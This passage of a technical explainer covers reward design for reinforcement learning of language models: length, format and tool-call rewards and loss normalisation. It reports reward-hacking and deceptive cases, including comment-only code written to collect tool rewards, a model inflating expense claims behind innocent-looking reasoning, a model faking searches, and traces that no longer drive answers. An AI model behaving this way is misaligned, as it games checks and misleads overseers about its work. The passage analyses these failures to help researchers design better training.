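One possible reason is that the reward counted correct labels, while the test used macro-F1, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. The best model that Dong and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 90.6% on this task but a macro-F1 of 0.851, which implies that one label is much more common than the other. A model can earn a good reward on such data by guessing the common label without reasoning.

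Dong and colleagues tried three fixes, each adding a length term to the reward. The table gives macro-F1 and approximate output length for Qwen.

| Reward | Query sensitivity | Tokens | Catalogue titles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Correct label only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| With a reward for any extra length | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
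| With a penalty below a target length | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| With a length bonus for correct answers | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

The first attempted fix was a reward that kept rising with length. The model then produced repetitive nonsense until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy collapsed.

The second set a target length and penalized outputs that fell short of it. With r as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, L as the output length, T as the target and λ as a small constant, the reward was:

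R = r + λ · min(0, L − T)

Outputs settled close to the target, but the model filled the space with coherent text that did nothing for the answer, then guessed.

The third repair paid for length only when the answer was correct, a form of gating:

R = r + λL if r = 1 and L < T

R = r otherwise

Here T was 1,000 tokens and λ was 0.0002. A correct answer of 170 tokens earned 1.034, one of 980 tokens earned 1.196, and a wrong answer earned 0 at any length. This was the only version that beat the untrained model on both tasks.

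The second and third repairs treat correct answers almost identically, at least below the target and with the same λ, but they treat wrong answers differently. When every label in a group is wrong, the rollouts' rewards under the second repair differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into full-sized advantages, so the model learns to write more on questions it is failing. Under the third repair, such a group has no effect.

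The third reward still encourages padding when the model would have been right anyway. In a group of correct answers, the longest one below 1,000 tokens gets the highest advantage, whatever it contains. The higher scores suggest that at least some of the new text was useful, but Dong and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether the traces reflect the model's real reasoning. They also give no final score for a model trained to answer directly, which would show whether the reasoning improved the score enough to justify the extra tokens. The reward for a correct answer drops at the target length, from about 1.2 at 999 tokens to exactly 1 at 1,000.

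### Reasoning about sound

The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in earlier audio models, which did best with little or no reasoning. The StepFun-Audio team found that these models tended to reason about a transcript instead of the sound, for instance by calling a song sad because of its lyrics rather than its minor key.

For audio questions, the team gave 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.2 for the presence of reasoning. Outputs stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens with the reasoning reward, but shrank from about 3,000 to below 1,500 within 60 iterations without it. Accuracy on MMAU, an audio benchmark, was 77.7% with the reasoning reward and 76.5% without, a difference of about 12 questions if the team used the common 1,000-question version.

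Unlike the composite reward, this one gave lower scores to outputs without reasoning. Checking only for the tags might not have worked, because the team's supervised training data put an empty think block before every example without reasoning, so the model already knew how to write one. Why the traces stayed so long is less clear, since the reward, as the team describes it, depended only on whether reasoning was present. Perhaps a model trained on long worked examples tends to keep reasoning once it starts.

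*Escape the Language Prior* (Xiao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, in which the reasoning trace shrank even though the reward covered format and included another model's check for contradictory or unfinished reasoning. The researchers compared plain GRPO with a variant that gives more weight to tokens that depend on the audio. The variant reached higher training accuracy (0.790 against 0.757) with shorter outputs (433.7 tokens against 477.0), which they interpret as a tendency to take shortcuts in reasoning.

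The 9% reduction in output length is far short of a collapse and doesn't seem to have done much harm. In a comparison using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, the variant averaged 70.46 on four held-out benchmarks and plain GRPO averaged 69.48. When the researchers added a penalty for ignoring the audio, outputs returned to about 472 tokens, training accuracy slipped to 0.778, and the held-out average rose to 71.39. The penalty targeted the model's attention to the recording rather than the length of its text, so the extra tokens may be a side effect of the improvement.

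Other developers have used rewards that push length both up and down. *Listen, Pause, and Reason* (2026) applies its length term only to correct answers, penalizes outputs that are too short or too long, and removes the length reward if any text follows the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards traces for meeting specific criteria, which tends to make them longer, and subtracts points in proportion to length. It reports that the two pressures balance at a stable length.

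### Runs in which the reasoning grows

The runs above do not show that reinforcement learning generally shortens reasoning. Tang and colleagues' Ring-Zero learned to write very long traces with a format rule that required only the tags and a proper stop. The table compares it with those runs.

| Run | Does reasoning raise accuracy? | Reward lost by not reasoning | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and logic, composite format | Usually, by a few points | None | Think block disappears |
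| Qwen on catalogue titles | No | None | Roughly halves |
| Qwen on query sensitivity | Yes, before training | None | Roughly halves |
| Step-Audio-R1, correctness only | A little, perhaps | None | Roughly halves |
| Step-Audio-R1, with format reward | A little, perhaps | 0.2 points | Stays long |
| Ring-Zero on competition maths | Yes, by a lot | None for format | Grows |

The clearest difference is how much reasoning improves accuracy. On the 2026 AIME, Ring-Zero's longest reasoning setting beat its shortest by more than 22 points. A model that guesses the answer to a competition problem is nearly always wrong, so the correctness reward alone is enough to keep it reasoning. On a yes-or-no task, a model that guesses is right at least half the time.

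The result also depends on the starting model. With the same reward on the same four Netflix tasks, Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on all four, while Qwen got worse on three. Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen's reasoning patterns come from mathematics and transfer poorly to questions of judgment. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models.

Some of Ring-Zero's growth also came from its loss function, which gave long, high-scoring rollouts extra influence. But the choice of loss probably can't prevent a collapse by itself. Dong and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's adjustment for output length, and Qwen's query sensitivity score still fell, to 0.758.

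Before training, a developer can check the most important condition, whether reasoning improves the model's scores, by running the starting model with and without reasoning on the same questions. If the scores are close, a tag reward is unlikely to preserve much reasoning, and the task may not need it.

### Traces that no longer affect the answer

Sometimes a model still writes a reasoning trace after training but no longer needs it. The post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what a trained model writes before its answer is left over from earlier in training.

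The main evidence comes from a model in *Do models say what they learn?*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. Models in this study learned their rules but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in their reasoning. Andy Arditi, who worked on the study, then forced a trained model to start its output with the recommendation, so it couldn't reason first. Its recommendations followed the rule 99.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.6% without it. The figure without reasoning rose to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis.

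The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar set-up. That may be too strong. If half of the applications should be approved, guessing would score 50%, and the forced answers keep only about 48% to 63% of the model's margin over guessing. The trace could still account for a good part of that margin, perhaps by carrying a cue that the model uses when it writes its answer, a possibility the post raises in a footnote.

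Still, the post gives a convincing account of how useless text can persist. Suppose that, early in training, the model approves a Canadian applicant and gives a steady job as its reason. The approval earns the reward, and since every token shares the rollout's advantage, the sentence about the job becomes more likely too. Later, the model learns to go straight from nationality to approval. By then the sentence makes no difference to the reward, so the reward doesn't push the model to drop it. Consistent with this account, the loan study found that training tended to increase mentions of an attribute if using it was associated with correct answers at the start, and to reduce them if it was associated with wrong ones.

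A reader of the post described a similar experiment with expense claims. The reward rose with the amount claimed, but the model lost points for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate its claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the reader deleted the reasoning.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this kind of problem to the reward, which covers whether the answer is accurate but not whether it depends on the reasoning. A format reward doesn't change that. A stable output length doesn't show that the model still uses its reasoning either, since the loan model would have passed any check for tags or length. The post's author and a reader agreed that a length penalty might remove the unused text, but on a task this simple it would probably remove all the reasoning.

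Forcing an immediate answer, as Arditi did, is a quick first test of whether a trace contributes. The test needs more than one prompt, because changing the wording alone moved the loan model's score by almost eight points.

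## Scoring tool calls

The quality of a tool call is easier to check than that of a reasoning trace because software executes the call. A search runs, a database returns a record, or the request fails. A reward function can score many parts of this process, but a call can score well on most of them and still produce a useless result.

### What a program can check

A tool call is text in a fixed format that software can run. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, an early systematic study of tool rewards, had models write their reasoning in think tags and their calls in a separate pair of tags. Each call gives the tool's name and its arguments, the details that the tool needs, in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. With TOOL_OPEN and TOOL_CLOSE standing for the tags, a call looks like this:

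```
TOOL_OPEN
{"name": "get_weather", "parameters": {"city": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}}
TOOL_CLOSE
```

The software runs the call, puts the result in separate tags and adds it to the conversation. The model then continues with another call or an answer.

Suppose the developer has recorded this call as the correct reference, but the model asks for Fahrenheit instead. The table lists the possible checks, ordered from the call's form to whether it achieves its purpose.

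| Check | What the program needs | Oslo call in Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| The tool tags are present | The text | Passes |
| The arguments parse | A JSON parser | Passes |
| The tool exists | The list of tools | Passes |
| The tool and argument names match | A reference call | Passes |
| The argument values match | A reference call | One of two |
| The number of calls is reasonable | A limit or a reference count | Passes |
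| The task is done | A reference answer or a judge | Fails |

### Partial credit or nothing

A reward that weights the tool name, argument names and argument values equally scores this call at (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 0.83, even though the user gets the wrong number. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 0. *SpaceTools* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward for one of its baselines, where a call earns 1 only if its tags are correct and its tool name and arguments exactly match the reference.

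The table shows the effect of each choice on a group with one correct call, one Fahrenheit call and two calls to the wrong tool, which receive no reward.

| Rollout | Equal thirds | Advantage | All or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 | +1.17 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Fahrenheit | 0.83 | +0.81 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong tool | 0 | −0.99 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong tool | 0 | −0.99 | 0 | −0.58 |

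Training makes the Fahrenheit call more likely under partial credit and less likely under all-or-nothing scoring, which gives it no more reward than a call to the wrong tool. When no call in a group is correct, only partial credit favours calls to the right tool.

The unwanted push towards Fahrenheit should fade as the model improves. In a group of three correct calls and one Fahrenheit call, the Fahrenheit call has an advantage of −1.73 under both rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Partial credit is therefore both most harmful and most useful when a model rarely makes a fully correct call.

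A program that scores the parts independently can also reward a call to the wrong tool. If the model calls a sea-temperature tool for Oslo in Celsius, the call still earns 0.67 because the arguments match. *ToolSample* (2025) avoids this by counting argument names only if the tool name is right. Exact matching can also penalize a correct call, since "Oslo, Norway" doesn't match "Oslo" even if the tool treats them alike.

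### ToolRL's comparison

Qian and colleagues used partial credit, in a more detailed form. For one reference call, their three scores are:

- name: the tool names that the model and the reference share, divided by all the tool names that either contains
- argument names: the same ratio for the names of the arguments
- argument values: one point for each value that exactly matches the reference

With several reference calls, the program pairs them with the model's calls in the way that gives the highest total, and adds up the argument scores. It then converts the total to a scale from −3 to 3:

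R = 6 × (total score / maximum score) − 3

The Oslo call scores 3 points (1 + 1 + 1) out of a possible 4 (1 + 1 + 2), which gives it a reward of 1.5. Each argument value counts for a point, so values carry more weight in calls with many arguments. A separate format reward adds 1 point if the required tags appear in the right order.

The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on 4,000 examples, sampling four rollouts for each. They then made the scoring stricter in stages and measured overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

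| Scoring of calls | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit throughout | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Names must match as a set, values score singly | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| All of a call's arguments or none | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Every call fully right, or nothing | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

Partial credit gave the best results on all three models, though its lead was less than two points on the 3B Qwen model. Qian and colleagues attribute its advantage to the sparse signal from strict rewards. Llama's results fit this explanation, as its accuracy on one of the main tests of writing tool calls fell from 74.38% to 52.00% with the strictest reward.

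It fits the smallest Qwen model less well. The model's accuracy on the same test barely changed, from 77.96% to 76.44%. But irrelevance detection, the share of questions with no suitable tool on which the model correctly makes no call, fell from 56.44% to 12.24%. The model trained with all-or-nothing scoring therefore called a tool on almost nine in ten of these questions. Much of the benefit of partial credit for this model came from making fewer calls when no tool was suitable.

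The relative weight of format and correctness also affected accuracy. When Qian and colleagues narrowed the correctness scale to run from −1 to 1, accuracy fell to 39.47%, 51.76% and 42.47% on the three models. Shifting weight gradually from format to correctness during training gave 45.71%, 53.81% and 46.85%, which beat the original reward on two models. Switching abruptly after 30 steps was worse than the original on all three. A bonus for longer reasoning lowered the smallest model's accuracy to 33.23% and raised Llama's by less than a percentage point.

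Later developers have not settled on one approach. In its review of this work, *MATCH* (2026) contrasts ToolRL with Tool-N1, which keeps the all-or-nothing rule, and Tool-Zero, which changes how strict the scoring is as training proceeds.

### Rewards for search agents

Matching calls to a reference works poorly for search because many different queries can find the same fact. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) instead scored the final answer and tested two additional rewards, one for format and one for what the search returned.

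Their format reward required reasoning, queries, results and answer to appear in the right tags and order. With λ as its weight, the total was:

| | Valid format | Invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

When the format weight λ is above 0.5, a wrong answer in a valid format scores higher than a right answer in an invalid one. The researchers tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and chose 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model's size. They found that a high weight sped up training but could make the final model worse.

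They compared training with and without the format reward in 12 pairs of runs, covering three sizes of Qwen2.5, base and instruction-tuned versions, and two training algorithms. With the reward, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose in eight pairs and fell in four, which is more mixed than their claim that it "consistently improves final model performance". The base models gained 4 percentage points on average and the instruction-tuned ones 0.1. This difference makes sense if the reward mainly teaches a model to write a query that the software can run, which an instruction-tuned model can often do already.

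The retrieval reward gave an extra 0.1 points to a wrong answer in a valid format if the search results contained the reference answer. This was meant to reward a good search even if the model then misused the results. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 in the other. Jin and colleagues suggest that the answer reward already encourages good queries, since finding the right passage makes a right answer more likely. The check is also crude, because a passage can contain the right year or name without supporting the answer.

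### Tiered penalties for malformed calls

Some reward functions score malformed output below every well-formed answer. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model alternates between reasoning in ordinary language and writing code for a logic solver, a program that can prove or disprove a formal statement. The model receives the solver's output as it works.

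The reward function checks for fatal errors, then for invalid formats, and scores the answer only if it finds neither. A valid output starts with 1 point and gains 3 for a correct answer or loses 3 for a wrong one. Each undefined tag deducts 0.005 points, up to a total of 1 point. Correct answers also lose a small amount if their length differs from the reference.

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid, right answer | Up to 4 |
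| Valid, wrong answer | −2 or slightly lower |
| Missing closing tag, unreadable answer, or 4 to 6 calls | −4 |
| Repetition, timeout, or more than 6 calls | −6 |

The last two figures follow from the paper's formula and constants. Its pseudocode gives −6 and −8, which would require a correctness weight of 5 instead of 3. The order of the tiers is the same either way.

The limit on calls creates a more serious problem, because a right answer with four calls scores −4, below a wrong answer with three. The paper also describes a milder penalty of 0.5 for each call above three, but in the pseudocode this penalty never applies, because the program has already rejected any output with four calls. Cao and colleagues found that most problems need no more than four verification steps, so the program probably rejects some sound solutions. It would be better to apply the milder penalty first and reject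 only runaway output.

During training, the average number of calls fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on six benchmarks from 49.8 to 51.9 for the 7B model and from 55.7 to 58.6 for the 14B model. Cao and colleagues did not test the reward without its tiers, so the penalties' contribution to these gains is unknown.

### Paying for completed steps

On longer tasks, a developer can reward progress without prescribing each call. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (2026), Dumitru, Rane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B at the data company Scale on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. Each task had a rubric, a list of criteria with some marked essential. An LLM judge checked the model's calls and outputs against each criterion.

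The reward was the fraction of essential criteria met, so a model that met three of five earned 0.6. The criteria covered both the steps and the final answer. Dumitru and colleagues argue that rewarding only the answer would give no signal on the 85% or more of attempts that fall short of a full solution, while rewarding only the steps would encourage the model to perform them without solving the task.

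They tested the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark in which it has to choose and combine tools to complete a request.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rubric items | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Pass rate, threshold 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Pass rate, threshold 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The trained model also repeated fewer calls and more often ended its work deliberately instead of reaching the step limit. This is a large improvement, but the researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the experiment doesn't show that the rubric reward works better than a simpler reward on the same tasks. Scale also built the training set and invites enquiries about it in the same post, so an independent replication would be valuable.

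In one example from the post, the model correctly found who commented on the first billing ticket and when they last logged in, but then looked for customer feedback in a stock-price tool and reported a 100% fall in billing tickets. Under a rubric that gives partial credit, this attempt can earn points for the login even though the user would receive a badly wrong report.

### Needless calls and avoided calls

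Rewards that depend on the number of calls can push a model towards making too many or too few.

*CodeDance* (2025), a study of a model that writes code to analyse images, documents the first problem. When the researchers rewarded every successful tool call, the model wrote code containing only comments. This code ran without errors, so the calls succeeded, but it computed nothing.

A similar problem occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" as a deceptive behaviour of the earlier GPT-5.1 Thinking. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI calls this "Calculator Hacking" and attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

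A reward for matching every reference call can encourage extra calls, because they can only improve the chance of a match. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes the model when its number of calls exceeds the reference number by more than an allowed margin. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead scales down the points for names and arguments when the model makes more calls than expected.

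Penalizing tool calls can instead lead a model to make too few. If a right answer earns 1 point and each call subtracts 0.1, three calls have to raise accuracy by 30 percentage points to be worth making. *S1-VL* (2026), a report on a model that can crop and inspect scientific images, describes a reward that gave a perfect tool score to outputs with no tool calls. Answering directly also avoided a check on whether the cropped image had been processed correctly, and the model stopped calling tools.

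S1-VL removed the points for avoiding tools and added a bonus for making at least one call, and the model no longer stopped using tools. The new bonus has a milder form of CodeDance's weakness, since one pointless crop would earn it.

Rewarding tool calls only where they help is safer. Before training, *ToolVision* (2026) runs the model on each question with and without tools, then gives the tool bonus only on questions where tools improve the results. For questions that need no tool, *Synthesize and Reward* gives 1 point for making no call and 0 otherwise.

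A drop in tool calls can be a sensible response to useless results rather than a fault in the reward. When Jin and colleagues replaced their search engine with one that returned random passages, the model quickly stopped searching. With a weak keyword search, it made more calls, apparently to compensate for poor results. A developer who sees the number of calls change should check what the tools are returning before adjusting the reward.

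### Keeping the tool's text out of the score

A finished transcript mixes the model's text with text that the tools returned. The tag and length rewards should score only the model's text. ToolRL largely avoids this mixing by splitting long tasks into single steps, so that earlier tool results are part of the prompt.

The format checker that Jin and colleagues published scans the whole transcript, including the search results, so a retrieved passage containing one of the required tags could make a correct rollout fail. The checker also can't distinguish real results from ones the model made up and put in the right tags, so the software has to prevent made-up results by stopping the model after each query.

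Length terms have a similar problem if they count tool output. Dumitru and colleagues note that the output of one verbose database query can fill half the space available for the conversation. If a length penalty counted that text, the model would lose points for it and could learn to avoid useful queries. If a length bonus counted it, the model could earn points by fetching long documents.

The simplest solution is to record who wrote each segment as the rollout is generated:

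```python
own = [s for s in segments if s.author == "model"]
own_text = "".join(s.text for s in own)
own_length = sum(len(s.tokens) for s in own)
```

The tag check then uses `own_text` and does not require tags that the software adds, while the length term uses `own_length`. Long results still take up space in the conversation, but the developer can truncate them before the model sees them, as Scale did, without changing the reward.

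## Writing a length reward

Once the program counts only the tokens the model wrote, the developer has to decide how that count affects the score. Most published length rewards aim to shorten outputs, because reasoning models often write far more than a question needs. These rewards differ mainly in which outputs lose points. Even without a length reward, the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the model, can lengthen or shorten outputs.

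### A hard cut-off

The simplest design stops the model at a fixed number of tokens and scores whatever it has written. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used it to shorten models that already reasoned at length. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare it with two other designs. With L as the limit, the reward is:

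R = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer

R = 0 otherwise

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 1 if it takes 3,900 tokens and 0 if it would need 4,100. A correct answer of 500 tokens also earns 1, so the model gains nothing by shortening an output that already fits. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length.

A single limit stops having an effect once the model's outputs fit within it. But starting with a very low limit risks cutting off nearly every rollout, which makes nearly every reward 0 and leaves the groups with no information. Hou and colleagues instead trained in several rounds, lowering the limit each time. This halved the reasoning length of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, with a 2% drop in performance.

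### A penalty that grows near the limit

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that penalizing every truncated output adds noise to the reward, because sound reasoning can lose points just for running long. When the researchers excluded truncated outputs from the update, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

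They then added what they call a soft overlong punishment, which increases gradually over the last stretch before the limit. With n as the output length, L as the limit and C as the length of the ramp:

R_length = 0 if n ≤ L − C

R_length = ((L − C) − n) / C if L − C < n ≤ L

R_length = −1 if n > L

DAPO used a limit of 20,480 tokens and a ramp of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384. An output of 18,432 tokens is halfway up the ramp and loses 0.5 points. The correctness reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which gives these totals:

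| Output length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

Even at the limit, a right answer scores higher than a short wrong one. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so the gain might differ in another order.

L in the formula is easy to set incorrectly because the paper calls 16,384 tokens the "expected maximum length", while the correct value is 20,480. A developer who enters 16,384 starts the penalty at 12,288 tokens and applies the full deduction from 16,384.

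DAPO and ThinkPrune treat truncated outputs differently because they have different aims. ThinkPrune started with a model that wrote too much, and the lost point made it write less. DAPO started with a base model that had yet to learn long reasoning, so punishing length too early could discourage that reasoning.

### A target in the prompt

A developer may want users to choose how long the model reasons. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in each prompt and rewarded the model for meeting it. With r as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T as the target, n as the length and α as a small constant:

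R = r − α · |T − n|

Suppose α is 0.0003 and the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 500 or 1,500 tokens misses the target by 500, so its reward is 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. A wrong answer of either length gets −0.15, because the length penalty applies whether or not the answer is correct.

The constant α has to suit the range of target lengths. With α at 0.0003, about 3,333 tokens of extra distance from the target cancel out the reward for a correct answer. If the target is 16,384 tokens, a wrong answer of 6,000 tokens gets a reward of about −3.1 and a right answer of 2,000 tokens gets about −3.3, so the model is rewarded more for the longer, wrong answer. A smaller α avoids this but makes short targets harder to enforce. Another option is to divide the distance by the target.

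A second version, L1-Max, treats the target length as a ceiling. Its prompt tells the model to "Think for maximum N tokens" (*Just Enough Thinking*, 2025). The Korean company Naver used both versions in sequence for a production model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), about 300 steps with the exact target taught the model to control its length, and about 100 steps with the ceiling then shortened its reasoning where possible. Aggarwal and Welleck had drawn targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, but Naver used only five targets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, so that the model would learn faster.

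### A comparison within the group

All of these designs require the developer to choose a number of tokens. The team behind Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoided this by comparing each output with the others in its group. With n_min and n_max as the shortest and longest lengths in the group:

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

A right answer receives λ. A wrong answer receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies this value by a weight β and adds the product to the correctness reward.

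```python
def group_length_terms(lengths, correct):
    low, high = min(lengths), max(lengths)
    if low == high:
        return [0.0] * len(lengths)
    terms = [0.5 - (n - low) / (high - low) for n in lengths]
    return [t if ok else min(0.0, t)
            for t, ok in zip(terms, correct)]
```

The table shows the scores for a group of four right answers, and for the same group with a long wrong answer added.

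| Answer | Score in the group of four | Score with the wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Right, 600 tokens | +0.17 | +0.44 |
| Right, 800 tokens | −0.17 | +0.39 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | −0.50 | +0.33 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | | −0.50 |

One unusually long output can therefore remove most of the pressure on the rest. The opposite problem occurs when the lengths are close together. Four right answers of 400, 402, 404 and 406 tokens would receive the same scores as the first four in the table, although a six-token difference is unlikely to matter. A developer could prevent this by ignoring length whenever the range is below some minimum.

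The rule for wrong answers stops the model from earning points with quick guesses. Without it, a wrong answer of 200 tokens would earn +0.5 because it would be the shortest in the group.

In *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) compare the length of each right answer only with the lengths of the other right answers. They subtract the mean length of the right answers from the answer's length, divide by the standard deviation to get z, and give the answer exp(−αz) points, with α at 0.05. The four right answers in the table would earn 1.07, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.94, whether or not the long wrong answer is included. This penalty is much gentler than Kimi's, unless β is small.

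They also give wrong answers −1 instead of 0. They argue that the expected reward is then positive only if an answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which should deter guessing. This deterrent effect is doubtful with GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages from scores of 1 and −1 as from scores of 1 and 0. Declining to answer wouldn't help the model either, since an output with no answer also counts as wrong. The penalty probably matters because it doubles the gap between right and wrong answers, which makes length less important by comparison.

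### A band around a reference length

If the training data contain good answers, a length reward can use their length as the target. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks such as selling a share of a flat. An LLM judge gave 1 point if the instructions contained no critical failure. The judge sometimes scored a wordier version higher even when the researchers had tried not to add information, so they added a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer.

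With q as the length of the model's answer divided by the length of the reference:

R = 1 if |q − 1| ≤ 0.2

R = exp(−5 · (|q − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8) otherwise

For a reference of 100 tokens, any answer between 80 and 120 tokens scores the full point. A 130-token answer scores 0.54, and an answer of 50 or 150 tokens scores 0.15. The program measures only the final answer, so the reasoning trace can be any length.

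| Model | Judge's score before training | After training, with length reward | Answer length / reference | After training, without length reward | Answer length / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 1.01 | 54.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 1.00 | 67.0 | 1.53 |

Chang and colleagues attribute the higher scores without the length reward to gaming the judge. Some of the extra words may have been useful, since missing times and quantities were common failures, but the judge is known to prefer longer text, so the scores are hard to trust.

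The length band and the judge's verdict are each worth up to one point, and the numbering of the steps is worth another point. If the steps are numbered correctly, sound instructions at twice the reference length earn about 2.01 points, barely more than the 2 points for flawed instructions at the right length. If correctness should come first, the length reward needs a lower weight.

### Choosing a design

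The table lists which outputs lose points under each design and which do not.

| Design | Outputs that lose points | Outputs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | Right answers that would finish after the limit | Everything that fits, and all wrong answers |
| Ramp near the limit | Right and wrong answers in the last stretch | Everything before the ramp |
| Target in the prompt | Anything longer or shorter than the target | Outputs exactly on target |
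| Comparison within the group | Right and wrong answers in the longer half of the group's range | Short wrong answers, which also gain nothing |
| Band around a reference | Final answers well above or below the reference length | Final answers within 20% of it, and all reasoning traces |

A ramp suits a developer who has a fixed memory or time limit but otherwise wants the model to reason freely. A cut-off is better for shortening the outputs of a model that already exceeds a known budget. The comparison within a group is useful when nobody knows how long an answer should be, and it adjusts to difficulty because each output is compared only with others for the same question. It also keeps rewarding shorter answers even when they are already short enough, so the developer has to decide when to stop training. A target in the prompt is worth the extra work only if somebody will set it after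 training. The band needs reference answers of a suitable length, and it makes most sense when a judge might reward padding.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with a cut-off, a prompt target and a group comparison, then measured their reasoning on decisions such as predicting whether a patient has diabetes. On Qwen3-8B, the cut-off shortened the traces by 42% and the group comparison by 65%. The larger reduction fits the design of the group comparison, which penalizes some outputs at every length. The results also show that a length reward can shorten reasoning on tasks that were not in the training data, so a developer should check results on those tasks too.

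### Length pressure from the loss

The published version of GRPO sums the contributions of a rollout's tokens and divides by the rollout's length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000. Each token in the longer answer then receives a quarter of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does. The table shows the effect for right answers (advantage +1) and wrong answers (advantage −1), ignoring GRPO's limit on the size of updates.

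| Rollout | Per token, with division | Total, with division | Per token, without | Total, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1 | +1 | +1,000 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | +0.00025 | +1 | +1 | +4,000 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −1 | −1,000 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −1 | −1 | −4,000 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing the loss by answer length encourages short right answers and long wrong ones. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division and the division by the standard deviation. The paper reports that this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and maintained reasoning performance. It also questions the common view that R1-Zero's growing outputs were a sign of developing reasoning skills, because the loss may have caused some of the growth.

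The problem also occurs in implementations of proximal policy optimization, the older method. The researchers checked several popular open-source ones, and all of them divided by response length, although the published formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Two other studies support parts of this account. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that models trained by imitation wrote more when their training data included wrong answers as well as right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected loss to test whether length bias explained the differences in performance between training on right answers and on wrong ones. The differences remained, so removing the bias doesn't necessarily change which training data work best.

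### Why Ring-Zero put the division back

Tang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Ring-Zero. They used no length term in the reward and controlled length largely through the loss. They left out the division in the first stage to encourage longer reasoning, but outputs kept growing, so they restored it in the second. In a separate comparison on their 104-billion-parameter model, outputs grew substantially without the division and stayed flat with it.

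Their argument is about a rollout's total influence on the model. Without the division, a right answer of 4,000 tokens has four times as much influence as one of 1,000 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also describes the arithmetic correctly, but it addresses the influence per token, which the division reduces in long answers.

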